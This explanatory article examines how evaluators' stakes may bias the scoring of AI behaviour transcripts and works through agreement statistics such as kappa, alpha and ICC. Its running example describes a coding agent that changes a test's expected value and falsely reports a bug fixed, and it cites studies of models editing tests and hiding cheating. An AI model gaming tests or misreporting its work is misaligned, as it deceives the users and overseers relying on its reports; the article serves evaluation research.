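# Evaluator stakes, allegiance and inter-rater reliability in the scoring of AI behaviour

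## Who scores recorded AI behaviour, and what each has at stake

Companies that build AI systems test how those systems behave, and so do outside evaluators and some government institutes. Much of this testing ends with a rater reading a stored transcript and giving it a score. The transcript records the requests the system received, the text it wrote and the actions it took, such as running a command or changing a file. The rater may be a person or an AI judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. Developers now rely on AI judges because testing produces hundreds of long transcripts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has used one in its checks for deception and similar tendencies in every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both human and AI raters usually work from a rubric, a set of written rules that breaks the judgement into criteria or scale points.

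Raters often disagree about the same recording. Inter-rater reliability is how far they agree, and researchers in psychology and medicine have measured it for decades. Scoring AI behaviour is more complicated because the raters tend to work for organisations that gain or lose by the result. A rater's stake is that gain or loss, whether in money, access to a model, reputation or progress towards a mission. An allegiance effect is a shift in scores towards the interest of the side a rater works for or identifies with. Whether developers, auditors and regulators show this effect when they score AI behaviour is an open question, and a hard one, because people also disagree for many reasons unrelated to interest.

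### One recording, several scores

Suppose a shop's checkout program should take 10% off large orders but doesn't. The owner asks an AI coding agent to fix it and gives the agent access to the whole project, including a short test that runs a £200 order through the program and checks that the answer is £180. The agent edits the program three times, and the test fails each time. The agent then writes in its working notes that the expected figure may be out of date, changes 180 to 200 in the test file, runs the test again and reports that the bug is gone, though customers still pay full price.

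The shop is invented, but real models have behaved similarly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by breaking the rules. Some 2025 models did so mostly by editing the tests, which the instructions had forbidden.

The score for a recording such as the checkout one depends on how much of it the rater sees. The simplest score is a yes or no. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a benchmark for this sort of cheating, used an automatic check that flags any edit to the test files, and it would flag the checkout recording. *EvilGenie* also used AI judges to classify each solution as reward hacking (getting a good result by a route that defeats the purpose of the task), a heuristic shortcut, or a legitimate attempt. The judges saw the problem and the agent's final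 program but not the test file, so on the checkout task they would have seen a program that doesn't work and no sign of tampering.

Some rubrics use finer categories. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates changing the tests or expected outputs from tampering with the machinery that runs the tests. *TestJack* (2026) rates the severity of confirmed tampering with the test machinery as "critical" and that of code that special-cases the tests' inputs as "high". Other rubrics use numbers. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), two AI judges give whole-number scores from 1 to 10, each with a short note of the evidence. They were rating the model that played the tester, but the format would suit the checkout agent just as well. One rater might see the agent's behaviour as a careless guess about an old test and give it a 3, while another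 might see the same behaviour as a cover-up and give it a 7.

A developer may hold back a release or retrain the model because of scores like these. Scores also feed into estimates of what a model can do. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon, the length of task (in the hours a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more than any public model METR had tested on the same set-up. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust, and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-run trend to judge that the model stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. One team produced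 all three estimates, so they differ because of the scoring rule rather than a clash of interests.

### What each party stands to gain or lose

A mild score usually lets a developer release on schedule, with less trouble from regulators or courts. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that AI developers have a vested interest in favourable audits. But a developer can also gain from a harsh score, which may reveal a fault before customers find it or earn the developer credit for candour. METR, for example, found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported its own model's cheating and concealment. Sometimes it isn't clear which score is milder. Counting an altered test as a failure makes a model look less capable, which helps a company that wants to appear safe but hurts one that wants to appear ahead of competitors.

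The auditor's most obvious stake is the fee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the lightest grade of audit, which lasts a few weeks to a few months, costs very roughly $300,000 to $600,000. It recommends that payment not depend on the findings, but warns that an auditor might still expect future work or continued access to depend on them. Access matters as much as money to a group that cannot work without it, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some experts also own shares in the companies they would be judging.

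Those stakes all favour lenient scoring, but an organisation's mission can have the opposite effect. An organisation whose purpose is to warn about dangerous AI gets attention, and perhaps donations, from an alarming result, and very little from a dull one. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would bar extra pay both for a favourable result and for finding more failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly rules out rewards that depend on the outcome, and adds that evaluators should keep full editorial control. Reputation ought to favour accuracy, since an auditor known for bad scoring should lose business in the long run, but only if somebody can tell that the scoring was bad.

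Regulators' stakes are the least documented, so what follows is mostly inferred from their position. An official who passes a system that later does harm will have to answer for it, whereas the harm from an overly harsh score is spread across a company and its customers and may never come to light. This asymmetry favours severity, as does a mandate that only makes sense if the risk is serious. Pressure from a government that wants its domestic AI industry to win would favour leniency, as would reluctance to reopen an earlier approval. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to shield a public oversight body from political shifts, but they mean the body that licenses evaluators, not one that scores transcripts. There seems to be no evidence on how fear of blame affects the scoring of AI behaviour.

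### Why two scores differ

If the developer's rater gave the checkout recording a 3 and the auditor's rater gave it a 7, chance, differences in strictness and different readings of the rubric could all contribute to the four-point gap. Evaluators need to account for these before attributing the rest to who pays whom.

Chance is the variation that appears when the same rater scores the same recording again. It can be small. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), an AI judge that went over the same recorded tasks twice returned the same yes-or-no verdict 98.2% of the time. Its agreement with a different automatic evaluator was 78.2%, so chance cannot account for much of that gap. (A steady judge may still be wrong, of course. It can repeat a mistake as reliably as anything else.)

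Strictness is a rater's general tendency to score harshly or mildly, regardless of whose system it is. If the auditor's rater gives everybody's agents two points more than other raters do, strictness accounts for two of the four points. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compared four AI judges with a panel of experts on simulated counselling transcripts. On two of the measures, all four judges scored above the panel, by averages of 0.93 to 1.93 points. General leniency doesn't seem to fully explain this, because a lenient rater should score high on every measure, and one of the four judges, Claude Opus 4.8, came within a tenth of a point of the panel on two others. Some of the gap may come from judges and experts understanding the first two measures differently.

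Different readings of a rule are probably the most underrated source of disagreement. Gabor and colleagues class any alteration of a test file as reward hacking, but they put deletion of the file after the tests have passed into a milder category, because the agent may only be tidying up. Google's Gemini deleted the test script in six runs and altered it in another, which counts as reward hacking. Its program was correct in all seven. Raters who read the transcripts correctly could still disagree about every run, because one who cares about harm would accept them all and one who cares about interference with the test would mark them all down.

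The checkout recording is ambiguous in the same way, because the agent's note that the expected figure may be out of date could be honest doubt or an excuse. *TestJack* allows such messages only as supporting evidence, but many rubrics let the rater decide how to treat them. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool in which one AI model stages test conversations and an AI judge scores the transcripts on 36 dimensions. One of these is a broad dimension for "misaligned behaviour", and Anthropic concedes that reasonable people will disagree about what belongs in it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, auditors also lack an agreed and detailed set of criteria.

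Allegiance is the part of the difference between raters' scores that depends on whose system is being scored or who will use the score. General strictness, by contrast, affects a rater's scores for every system. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) tries to separate the two by having AI judges from four providers score identical material. After adjustment for each judge's general severity, a lean towards the judge's own provider remained. But there was only one judge and one scored model per provider, so the lean could equally reflect a preference for a familiar writing style.

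In practice these sources overlap. A rater who would never call an altered test acceptable might still choose the narrower reading of "tampering" when the agent belongs to their employer, and the resulting disagreement would appear to be about a definition. When a rubric is vague, allegiance can affect scores without anyone having to defend an absurd one.

### How allegiance gets into a score

One way an evaluator's stake can influence scores is through hiring, even when every rater scores sincerely. A developer might hire people who think its approach to safety is sound, while a campaigning evaluator might hire people who are worried. Kalkar and colleagues cite a finding by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva that many current evaluators share social networks and schools of thought with the staff of the companies they assess. If a developer and an auditor recruit from the same small circle,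 their raters may agree closely and still share a bias, so high agreement between them would be weak evidence of neutrality.

Bias can also affect a rater's judgement without the rater noticing. Kalkar and colleagues draw on Itiel Dror's work on expert decision-making, which describes how unintended bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. The transcript of the checkout recording contains both the note about the old figure and the false report that the bug was gone. The developer's rater might dwell on the note, and the auditor's rater on the false report.

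Evaluators may also shade a score on purpose. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid for their own ratings and could take a security to another agency if the first refused it the top grade, and risky mortgage securities ended up with top ratings. They expect similar pressure towards leniency wherever AI companies can shop around for an evaluator. The episode shows that such incentives can corrupt ratings on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that analysts inflated the ratings on purpose, since analysts who had sincerely convinced themselves that the securities deserved the top grade would have issued the same ratings.

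Blinding means hiding from the rater whose system is under review, or which side will use the score. It removes the information that drift and deliberate shading depend on, unless the transcript identifies the system through its style or a name left in a file. It does little against selection. A rater whom an organisation chose for being alarmed about AI will still be alarmed when the system's name is hidden, and their scores will look like those of a rater who is merely strict.

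### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have had raters from a developer, an outside auditor and a regulator score the same recordings. In late 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgements among the subjects that need research. A direct test would need a crossed design, in which every rater scores every recording, so that differences between the groups could not come from their having scored different recordings. It would also need some raters working blind, and recordings from several developers' systems to distinguish strictness from allegiance.

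A developer and an outside body can use the same testing tool. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used an early version of Petri in its own testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic had assessed with the same tool. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a later version, is a joint project with the institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their faults. Even with a shared tool, an evaluator's stake could affect the scores. Anthropic encourages users to edit the scoring dimensions and thresholds, and a stake could influence those edits or the choice of judge before any transcript is scored.

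The remaining evidence is indirect. Experiments outside AI have tested how a stake affects experts retained by one side of a dispute, but those experts were not scoring AI transcripts. Experiments with AI judges do use AI transcripts, but sharing a developer with the model under review is a weak substitute for having a salary or a reputation to lose. Developers and outside evaluators have published reports on the same model, but they usually ran different tests. Those reports also seldom disclose the evaluators' stakes. Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed how auditors were selected and paid, and the average was 0.15.

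## How agreement between raters is calculated

If raters from a developer and an auditor ever scored the same recordings, people would first want a measure of how far they agreed. Researchers can choose from at least seven such measures, most of them borrowed from psychology, medicine and the study of media content. The choice matters here because several of them would not reveal a bias towards one side at all.

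Suppose one rater from each organisation reviews the same 100 recordings of coding agents and flags those in which they think the agent tampered with a test. Here are two possible results.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 10 | 10 |
| Only the auditor's rater flags | 18 | 10 |
| Only the developer's rater flags | 2 | 10 |
| Neither flags | 70 | 70 |

In case 1, the auditor's rater flags 28 recordings and the developer's rater flags 12. In case 2, each rater flags 20. Anyone looking for an allegiance effect would want to know more about case 1 and probably pass over case 2.

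### Agreement beyond chance

The raters gave the same label to 80 of the 100 recordings, so percentage agreement is 80% in both cases. This measure is easy to calculate and understand, and James (2026) still considers it a useful baseline in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research. Its weakness is that raters often agree by chance. If two raters each flagged 20 recordings at random, they would, on average, both flag 4 and both clear 64, which is 68% agreement.

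Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, subtracts the luck:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater flags. The numerator is the agreement the raters reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. In case 1, both raters would by chance flag 0.28 × 0.12 = 0.034 of the recordings and clear 0.72 × 0.88 = 0.634 of them, so Pₑ is 0.667 and kappa is 0.133 / 0.333 = 0.40. In case 2, Pₑ is 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68, and kappa is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.38.

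Kappa is slightly higher in the lopsided case because raters with different flag rates agree less often by chance, so the same 80% agreement exceeds chance by more. This is the opposite of what a study of allegiance needs, although the difference is tiny.

Krippendorff's alpha has no such quirk. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

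Dₒ is the observed disagreement. Dₑ is the disagreement that would arise if chance paired the labels up from one common pool, regardless of who gave them. For two raters and a yes-or-no label this reduces to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁)

where n is the number of labels (200, two for each recording), d is the number of recordings on which the raters disagree (20), n₁ is the number of flags (40) and n₀ the number of clears (160). Alpha is then 1 − (199 × 20) / (160 × 40) = 0.378. It is 0.378 in both cases, since the pool holds 40 flags whether they split 28 and 12 or 20 and 20.

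(James describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters with unordered categories and nothing missing. Case 1 is a counterexample, if a small one. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, pair alpha with an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which uses kappa's formula with a pooled flag rate. Pi is 0.375 in both cases, and alpha approaches it as the number of recordings grows.)

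Neither coefficient shows that 18 of the 20 disagreements in case 1 are in the same direction. Someone given only the alpha could not tell the two cases apart, and someone given only the kappas might guess wrong. As Geijer and colleagues point out, alpha does not distinguish systematic bias from random effects. A test for direction has to use the number of disagreements in each direction, 18 and 2.

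### When the behaviour is rare

Serious misbehaviour may appear in only a few recordings out of a hundred, and kappa can then be low even when raters agree on nearly all the recordings. In each row below, two raters disagree on four recordings out of 100, two in each direction, so they agree on 96%. Only the frequency of the behaviour changes between rows. The last column gives Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa.

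| Both flag | Both clear | Flagged by both, out of those flagged by either | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 48 | 48 of 52 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 88 | 8 of 12 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 94 | 2 of 6 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 96 | 0 of 4 | −0.02 | 0.96 |

Kappa falls because chance agreement rises. When both raters clear nearly everything, they would agree nearly all the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. That room, 1 − Pₑ, is 0.50 in the top row and 0.04 in the bottom row, so the same four disagreements take up a much larger share of it in the bottom row.

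Kappa can be very low or undefined even when raters almost always agree. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters applied a hospital checklist to extracts from medical records. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, but kappa was 0.027. On five others they agreed completely, and kappa was undefined because chance agreement was also 100%, which made the formula zero divided by zero.

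The statistician Kilem Gwet attributed the problem to kappa's chance term and proposed a different one. His coefficient, AC1, has the same form as kappa, but for a yes-or-no label its Pₑ is 2π(1 − π), where π is the pooled share of flags. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term can never exceed 0.5, however uneven the labels are. In the 100-recording example, π is 0.2, so Pₑ is 0.32 and AC1 is 0.48 / 0.68 = 0.71 in both cases, almost twice the kappa. Clinical data show similar gaps. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, four pairs of raters diagnosed schizoid personality disorder, and each pair agreed at least 88% of the time. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757.

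The bottom row of the table suggests that a low kappa is sometimes appropriate, although low kappas like these are often called a paradox. The two raters in that row never flagged the same recording. If the goal is to find tampering, their 96% agreement is worthless, and the AC1 of 0.96 does not show this. The third column is more useful than either coefficient. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly recommends reporting kappa alongside accuracy figures for each category.

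Rarity also makes kappas hard to compare. The same raters will tend to get a higher kappa on a test set chosen to include many suspicious recordings than on ordinary recordings. Geijer and colleagues say that kappa values can be compared between studies only in broad terms.

### More than two raters

A three-way comparison of developer, auditor and regulator needs a coefficient for several raters. Fleiss' kappa counts agreeing pairs. If N raters score a recording, and f of them flag it while c clear it, the agreement on that recording is

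P = [f(f − 1) + c(c − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

Fleiss' kappa starts from P, the share of rater pairs that agree on a recording. With three raters, P is 1 if all three flag the recording and one third if two flag it and one clears it, since only one of the three pairs agrees. The average of P over all recordings replaces Pₒ in Cohen's formula, and Pₑ is the sum of the squared pooled shares of flags and clears. The raters can be different people from one recording to the next, but every recording must have the same number of scores. Like Cohen's unweighted kappa, Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of categories and can be low for rare behaviour even when raters mostly agree.

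Fleiss' kappa is poorly suited to studying allegiance because it treats the raters as interchangeable. If two parties flag a recording and the third clears it, the formula scores agreement on that recording as one third, whichever party dissented. A developer who dissents every time therefore produces the same kappa as three parties who take turns dissenting. Separate kappas for each pair of parties would at least show which parties disagree.

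Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters, even when some scores are missing. A recording with only one score is left out, since there is nothing to compare it with, and each of the others counts in proportion to its number of scores. The weight given to a disagreement depends on the type of scale. For unordered categories every mismatch counts as 1, and for numerical scores a mismatch counts as the squared difference. In an example worked through by Krippendorff, four observers score 12 items, with seven scores missing. Alpha for these same scores is 0.743 if they are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, 0.849 as numbers with equal steps and 0.797 as quantities with a true zero. An alpha reported without its scale is therefore hard to interpret.

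### Ordered scales

On a severity scale, a rater who says "mild" when a colleague says "severe" disagrees more than one who says "moderate". Plain kappa counts both as simple misses. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Linear weights count a disagreement in proportion to the number of steps between the two scores, while quadratic weights use the square of that number. If one rater gives the checkout recording a 3 and another gives it a 7, the disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point gap under linear weights and sixteen times as much under quadratic weights.

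The choice of weights can change the result a lot. For example, two raters might each call 40 of 100 recordings mild, 30 moderate and 30 severe, and agree on 80 of them. If all 20 disagreements are one step apart, half between mild and moderate and half between moderate and severe, plain kappa is 0.70, linearly weighted kappa is 0.78 and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.86. If all 20 are between mild and severe, plain kappa is still 0.70, but the weighted values are 0.56 and 0.42. There's no neutral way to pick the weights, because the choice depends on how much worse a two-step disagreement is than a one-step disagreement for the purpose at hand.

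Weighted kappa compares only two raters at a time. With more raters, researchers can average it over all pairs, as *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* did with kappas for people judging strain in manual work. Swapping the two raters leaves weighted kappa unchanged, so it can't show which of them was harsher. James writes that it captures the direction of a disagreement as well as its size, which can't be right if direction is meant in that sense.

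### Numerical scores and the two forms of ICC

For scores such as the 1-to-10 ratings that some AI judges give, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It splits the variation in the scores into a part that comes from the recordings (some are worse than others), a part that comes from the raters (some are harsher than others) and a remainder. Reliability is the recordings' share. There are two main ways of working out that share, and they differ in whether the raters' part counts against it:

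Consistency = V(recordings) / [V(recordings) + V(remainder)]

Absolute agreement = V(recordings) / [V(recordings) + V(raters) + V(remainder)]

Suppose the developer's rater scores four recordings 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the auditor's rater scores them 4, 6, 8 and 10, with higher numbers meaning worse behaviour. The recordings' average scores are 3, 5, 7 and 9, which have a variance of 6.67. The raters' average scores are 5 and 7, which have a variance of 2. The auditor's rater scores every recording exactly two points higher, so there is no remainder. (With a remainder, both variances would need a small correction first.) Consistency is 6.67 / 6.67 = 1.00, and absolute agreement is 6.67 / (6.67 + 2) = 0.77.

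A study of allegiance needs the absolute-agreement form, because the consistency form removes the steady two-point gap that the study is meant to detect. An ordinary correlation also ignores the gap, so it too would be 1.00 here. The consistency form is the right choice when only the ranking matters, for instance when a team wants to pick out the ten worst recordings for closer study.

Even the absolute form of the ICC can be high when one rater is consistently harsher. A value of 0.77 counts as "excellent" on one common scale, although the auditor's rater was two points harsher on every recording. The ICC also depends on how varied the recordings are. If the developer's rater had given 4, 5, 6 and 7 and the auditor's 6, 7, 8 and 9, the gap would still be two points, but absolute agreement would fall to 0.45. It seems safer to report the average gap in points as well, which is 2 in both examples.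 If the recordings come from several companies and the developer's rater is lenient only towards the developer's own, part of that leniency is counted in the remainder and lowers both forms of the ICC.

Researchers don't always have good reasons for the form of intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) they choose. *Inter-Rater Reliability of the Structured Interview of DSM-IV Personality (SIDP-IV)*, a study of adolescent patients, used the consistency form because most of its data were continuous. Continuous data are a reason to use an ICC instead of kappa, but they don't help in choosing between forms of ICC. *Inter-examiner reliability of radiographic measurements from Open-mouth lateral bending cervical radiographs* also used the consistency form, which ignores constant offsets between examiners, but its researchers reasonably checked for these by examining the differences between examiners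 separately.

Statistical papers label the forms of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with numbers. ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement for a single rater drawn from a larger population of raters, and ICC(3,1) measures consistency for a single rater from a fixed group. ICC(1,1) is for studies in which a different random set of raters scores each recording. A "k" in place of the second number, as in ICC(2,k), means the coefficient applies to the average of k raters' scores.

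### What averaging can and cannot repair

Averages are more reliable than single scores. If one rater's reliability is R, the reliability of the mean of k such raters is

R_k = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), hearing specialists scored consultations without knowing whether a person or an AI system had conducted them. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.57 for a single rater and 0.73 for the average of two, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Averaging their ratings raised the ICC from 0.269 to 0.525.

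Averaging scores reduces only the errors that differ between raters. Each score can be modelled as the severity the recording deserves, plus a bias shared by everyone on the rater's side, plus the rater's personal error. Averaging k raters divides the variance of the personal errors by k but leaves the shared bias unchanged. If an auditor's raters all score two points too high and their personal errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, averaging nine raters reduces that standard deviation to 0.5 points, but the shared bias is still two points. The panel looks more trustworthy than a single rater because another nine raters from the same organisation would give almost the same average.

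A reliability study that uses only a developer's own staff as raters would not detect a bias they all share, even with the absolute form of the ICC. A shared bias doesn't make the raters' scores differ from one another, so it adds nothing to V(raters). The formula for ICC(2,k) also assumes that the raters are a random sample of all the raters one cares about, but these raters are a sample of only the developer's staff.

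Mixed panels are better, but the mix affects the scores. In the four-recording example, one rater from each side gives averages of 3, 5, 7 and 9. Adding a second auditor's rater who thinks like the first raises every average by a third of a point. The psychiatrists also differed in how strictly they scored, though they had no opposing stakes and didn't know which model had written which reply. One of them scored higher than another in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, and Jafari and colleagues traced the pattern to different clinical outlooks. Averaging nearly doubled the ICC, but a panel with two psychiatrists of the stricter outlook would have produced stricter averages.

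### Thresholds

The most popular scale for judging whether a kappa of 0.40 is good comes from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. A later scale by McHugh is more demanding. McHugh's "weak", "moderate" and "strong" bands each start 0.01 lower than the table shows.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | moderate |
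| 0.81–0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

Researchers usually judge alpha by Krippendorff's thresholds, which require at least 0.800 for reliable data and at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Many studies use Cicchetti's guidelines for the ICC, which classify values below 0.40 as poor and values of 0.75 or above as excellent.

These cutoffs are all conventions. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary, and no calculation supports 0.667 as a cutoff. How much agreement is enough depends on what the scores are for. A kappa of 0.5 might be enough for choosing which recordings to review again, but it would be far too low if a single rater's flag could stop a release.

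In the 100-recording example, the label for the same scores depends on the coefficient. A kappa of 0.40 or 0.38 is "fair", while an alpha of 0.378 is well below the threshold for tentative conclusions. An AC1 of 0.71 would be "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale, although Geijer and colleagues consider that scale inappropriate for AC1. An organisation could therefore make the scoring look sound or hopeless by its choice of coefficient, which is a good reason to choose the coefficient before scoring begins.

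The labels are also more precise than the data justify. With 100 recordings, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa in case 1 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.63, or from "slight" to "substantial".

High agreement doesn't show that raters are measuring the right thing, because two raters who follow the same flawed rule would agree perfectly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests whether AI models correctly decide when to ask a user before acting. A three-line rule based on risky words, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the test, matched the human labels on 69.1% of scenarios and beat eight of the ten models. But the rule's decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that differed in something important, such as whether a deletion could be undone.

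### What a reliability report should state

Anyone who wants to use a reliability figure to judge whether stakes affected the scores needs to know:

- How many recordings and raters there were, whom each rater worked for, and whether every rater scored every recording. In the study by Li and colleagues, one of the four raters saw only Chinese consultations and gave the AI system the largest advantage. Without that rater, the advantage in Chinese fell from 1.75 points to about 1.3, and the design could not show whether language or the rater was responsible.
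- What the raters knew about the source of the recordings, and whether they scored alone. If they discussed a recording first, the more senior rater may have settled the matter, and the coefficient then measures something else.
- The scale, and any merging of categories afterwards. The three people who labelled the *DelegationBench* scenarios reached an alpha of 0.543 on whether the agent should act at all, and 0.437 on which of four responses it should give.
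- The exact coefficient, including the weights for a weighted kappa, the type of scale for alpha and the form of the ICC. For the ICC, the report should also say whether the figure describes one rater or an average.
- A confidence interval, and the number of missing scores with the reasons for them.
- Agreement within each organisation and between each pair of organisations. A high figure within each and a low one between them would suggest that the sides differ in some systematic way, though not why.
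- Each rater's flag rate or average score, and the full table of who flagged what. The main result should also appear with each rater left out in turn. Li and colleagues did this, and the AI system's overall advantage stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 points.

Publishing the individual scores, with codes for each rater and their employer, would cover much of this list. Readers could then calculate whichever coefficient they trust and see the 18 and the 2 for themselves.

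## How a lean towards one side is separated from strictness and chance

In the 100-recording example, the auditor's rater alone flagged 18 recordings and the developer's rater alone flagged 2. If both raters were equally ready to flag, each of those 20 disagreements could as easily have gone the other way, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how far such a split is from even:

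χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b and c are the numbers of disagreements in each direction. For a split of 18 to 2, the statistic is 16² / 20 = 12.8, and for a split of 10 to 10 it is 0. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about one time in 20, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 2 about four times in 10,000.

The test ignores the recordings on which the raters agree, so it has little data to use when misbehaviour is rare. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, shuffling the answer options on 100 exam questions changed GPT-5.5's result on only four, each time from wrong to right, and an exact version of the test gave a probability of 0.125. Even if every disagreement goes the same way, at least six are needed to bring the probability below the usual 0.05. The test also assumes that the disagreements are independent. If the 18 flags all came from one coding task that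 the agent attempted 18 times, they would be much weaker evidence of a lean.

So the two raters in the example almost certainly differ, but the 12.8 could result from strictness, different readings of "tampering" or allegiance. No statistic can separate these explanations with one rater from each organisation and only one company's recordings.

### Subtracting strictness

To get further, raters from both sides have to score both sides' systems. Suppose raters from companies X and Y score recordings of both companies' agents from 1 to 10, where higher is worse, and their averages are these:

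| | X's recordings | Y's recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Raters from X | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Raters from Y | 4.5 | 4.5 |

X's raters score X's agent 1.5 points lower than Y's raters do, which could just mean that they are mild. But they score Y's agent half a point higher than Y's raters do, so they aren't mild in general. The strictness-adjusted difference (economists would call it a difference-in-differences) subtracts one gap from the other:

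(3.0 − 4.5) − (5.0 − 4.5) = −2.0

Now suppose that X's raters give 3.0 to X's agent and 4.0 to Y's, while Y's raters give 4.5 and 5.5. X's raters are still 1.5 points milder on their own agent, but they are 1.5 points milder on the rival's too:

(3.0 − 4.5) − (4.0 − 5.5) = 0

This time the whole gap is strictness.

The subtraction works because each average equals how badly the agent behaved plus how strict the raters are, minus any discount they give their own company. The agent's behaviour cancels inside each bracket, and strictness cancels between the brackets. Only the sum of the two discounts remains, so the −2.0 measures the two sides' combined lean. X's raters might be taking two points off for their own agent, or each side might be taking off one. Raters with no stake in either company could show how the lean is divided. If they scored X's agent 4.0 and Y's 5.0, the same subtraction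 against their scores would give a lean of one point on each side. The neutral raters' own strictness wouldn't affect this result.

The scores from X's raters alone can't show whether they favour their own agent, because one agent may have behaved better than the other. In the strictness-only example, both X's and Y's raters score X's agent a point lower, presumably because Y's agent behaved worse. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tried looking only at each family's own judges, using AI judges from four model families, and the resulting "bias" scores had a correlation of 0.95 with how good each family's answers were. Comparing different judges on the same family's answers gave a usable measure. These judges chose between pairs of answers, so none could be generous to everyone and one comparison was enough. Scores on a scale also need the second subtraction. In *Evaluating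 medical AI under missing information*, that subtraction reduced GPT-5.5's apparent favour towards its own answers from 0.16 to 0.11 and changed Grok 4.3's from −0.05 to +0.04.

Chance is hard to rule out when there are few companies, even with many recordings. That study's permutation test calculated the lean for all 24 ways of matching its four judges to its four models, treating each matched pair as if it shared a provider. The true matching gave the largest lean, so the p-value was 1/24, or about 0.04. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with four companies, and with three the lowest is 1/6.

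A lean that remains after the subtraction may still not be allegiance. X's raters may regard some behaviour, such as deleting the test file once the tests have passed, as tidying up, whichever agent does it. If X's agent does it most, they will seem to favour X. Researchers can guard against this by choosing recordings in which both agents do the same things. X's raters may also know from experience what an odd message in their own system's logs means, in which case their milder score could be more accurate.

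Judges can differ greatly in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The judges' correlations with the human scores were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by as much as 219 points. Calibrating each judge on 30 to 100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could fix, though it did not remove the disagreements particular to each judge. For AI behaviour, the natural calibration set would be recordings of a system in which none of the parties has a stake.

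### Raters without a system of their own

Auditors and regulators don't build the systems they score, so the table has no "own" column for them. Their stake depends on who commissioned the work and how the score will be used. A researcher can randomly vary both of these instead.

Forensic psychology offers a model for testing whether evaluators lean towards the side they work for. Experts in court tend to give scores that suit the side that hired them, but this may be because lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, describe an experiment that removed this choice. Researchers led 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to believe that they were assessing sex offenders for the prosecution or for the defence, with the side assigned at random. The experts all scored the same four case files,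 and their scores still tended to favour the side they believed was paying.

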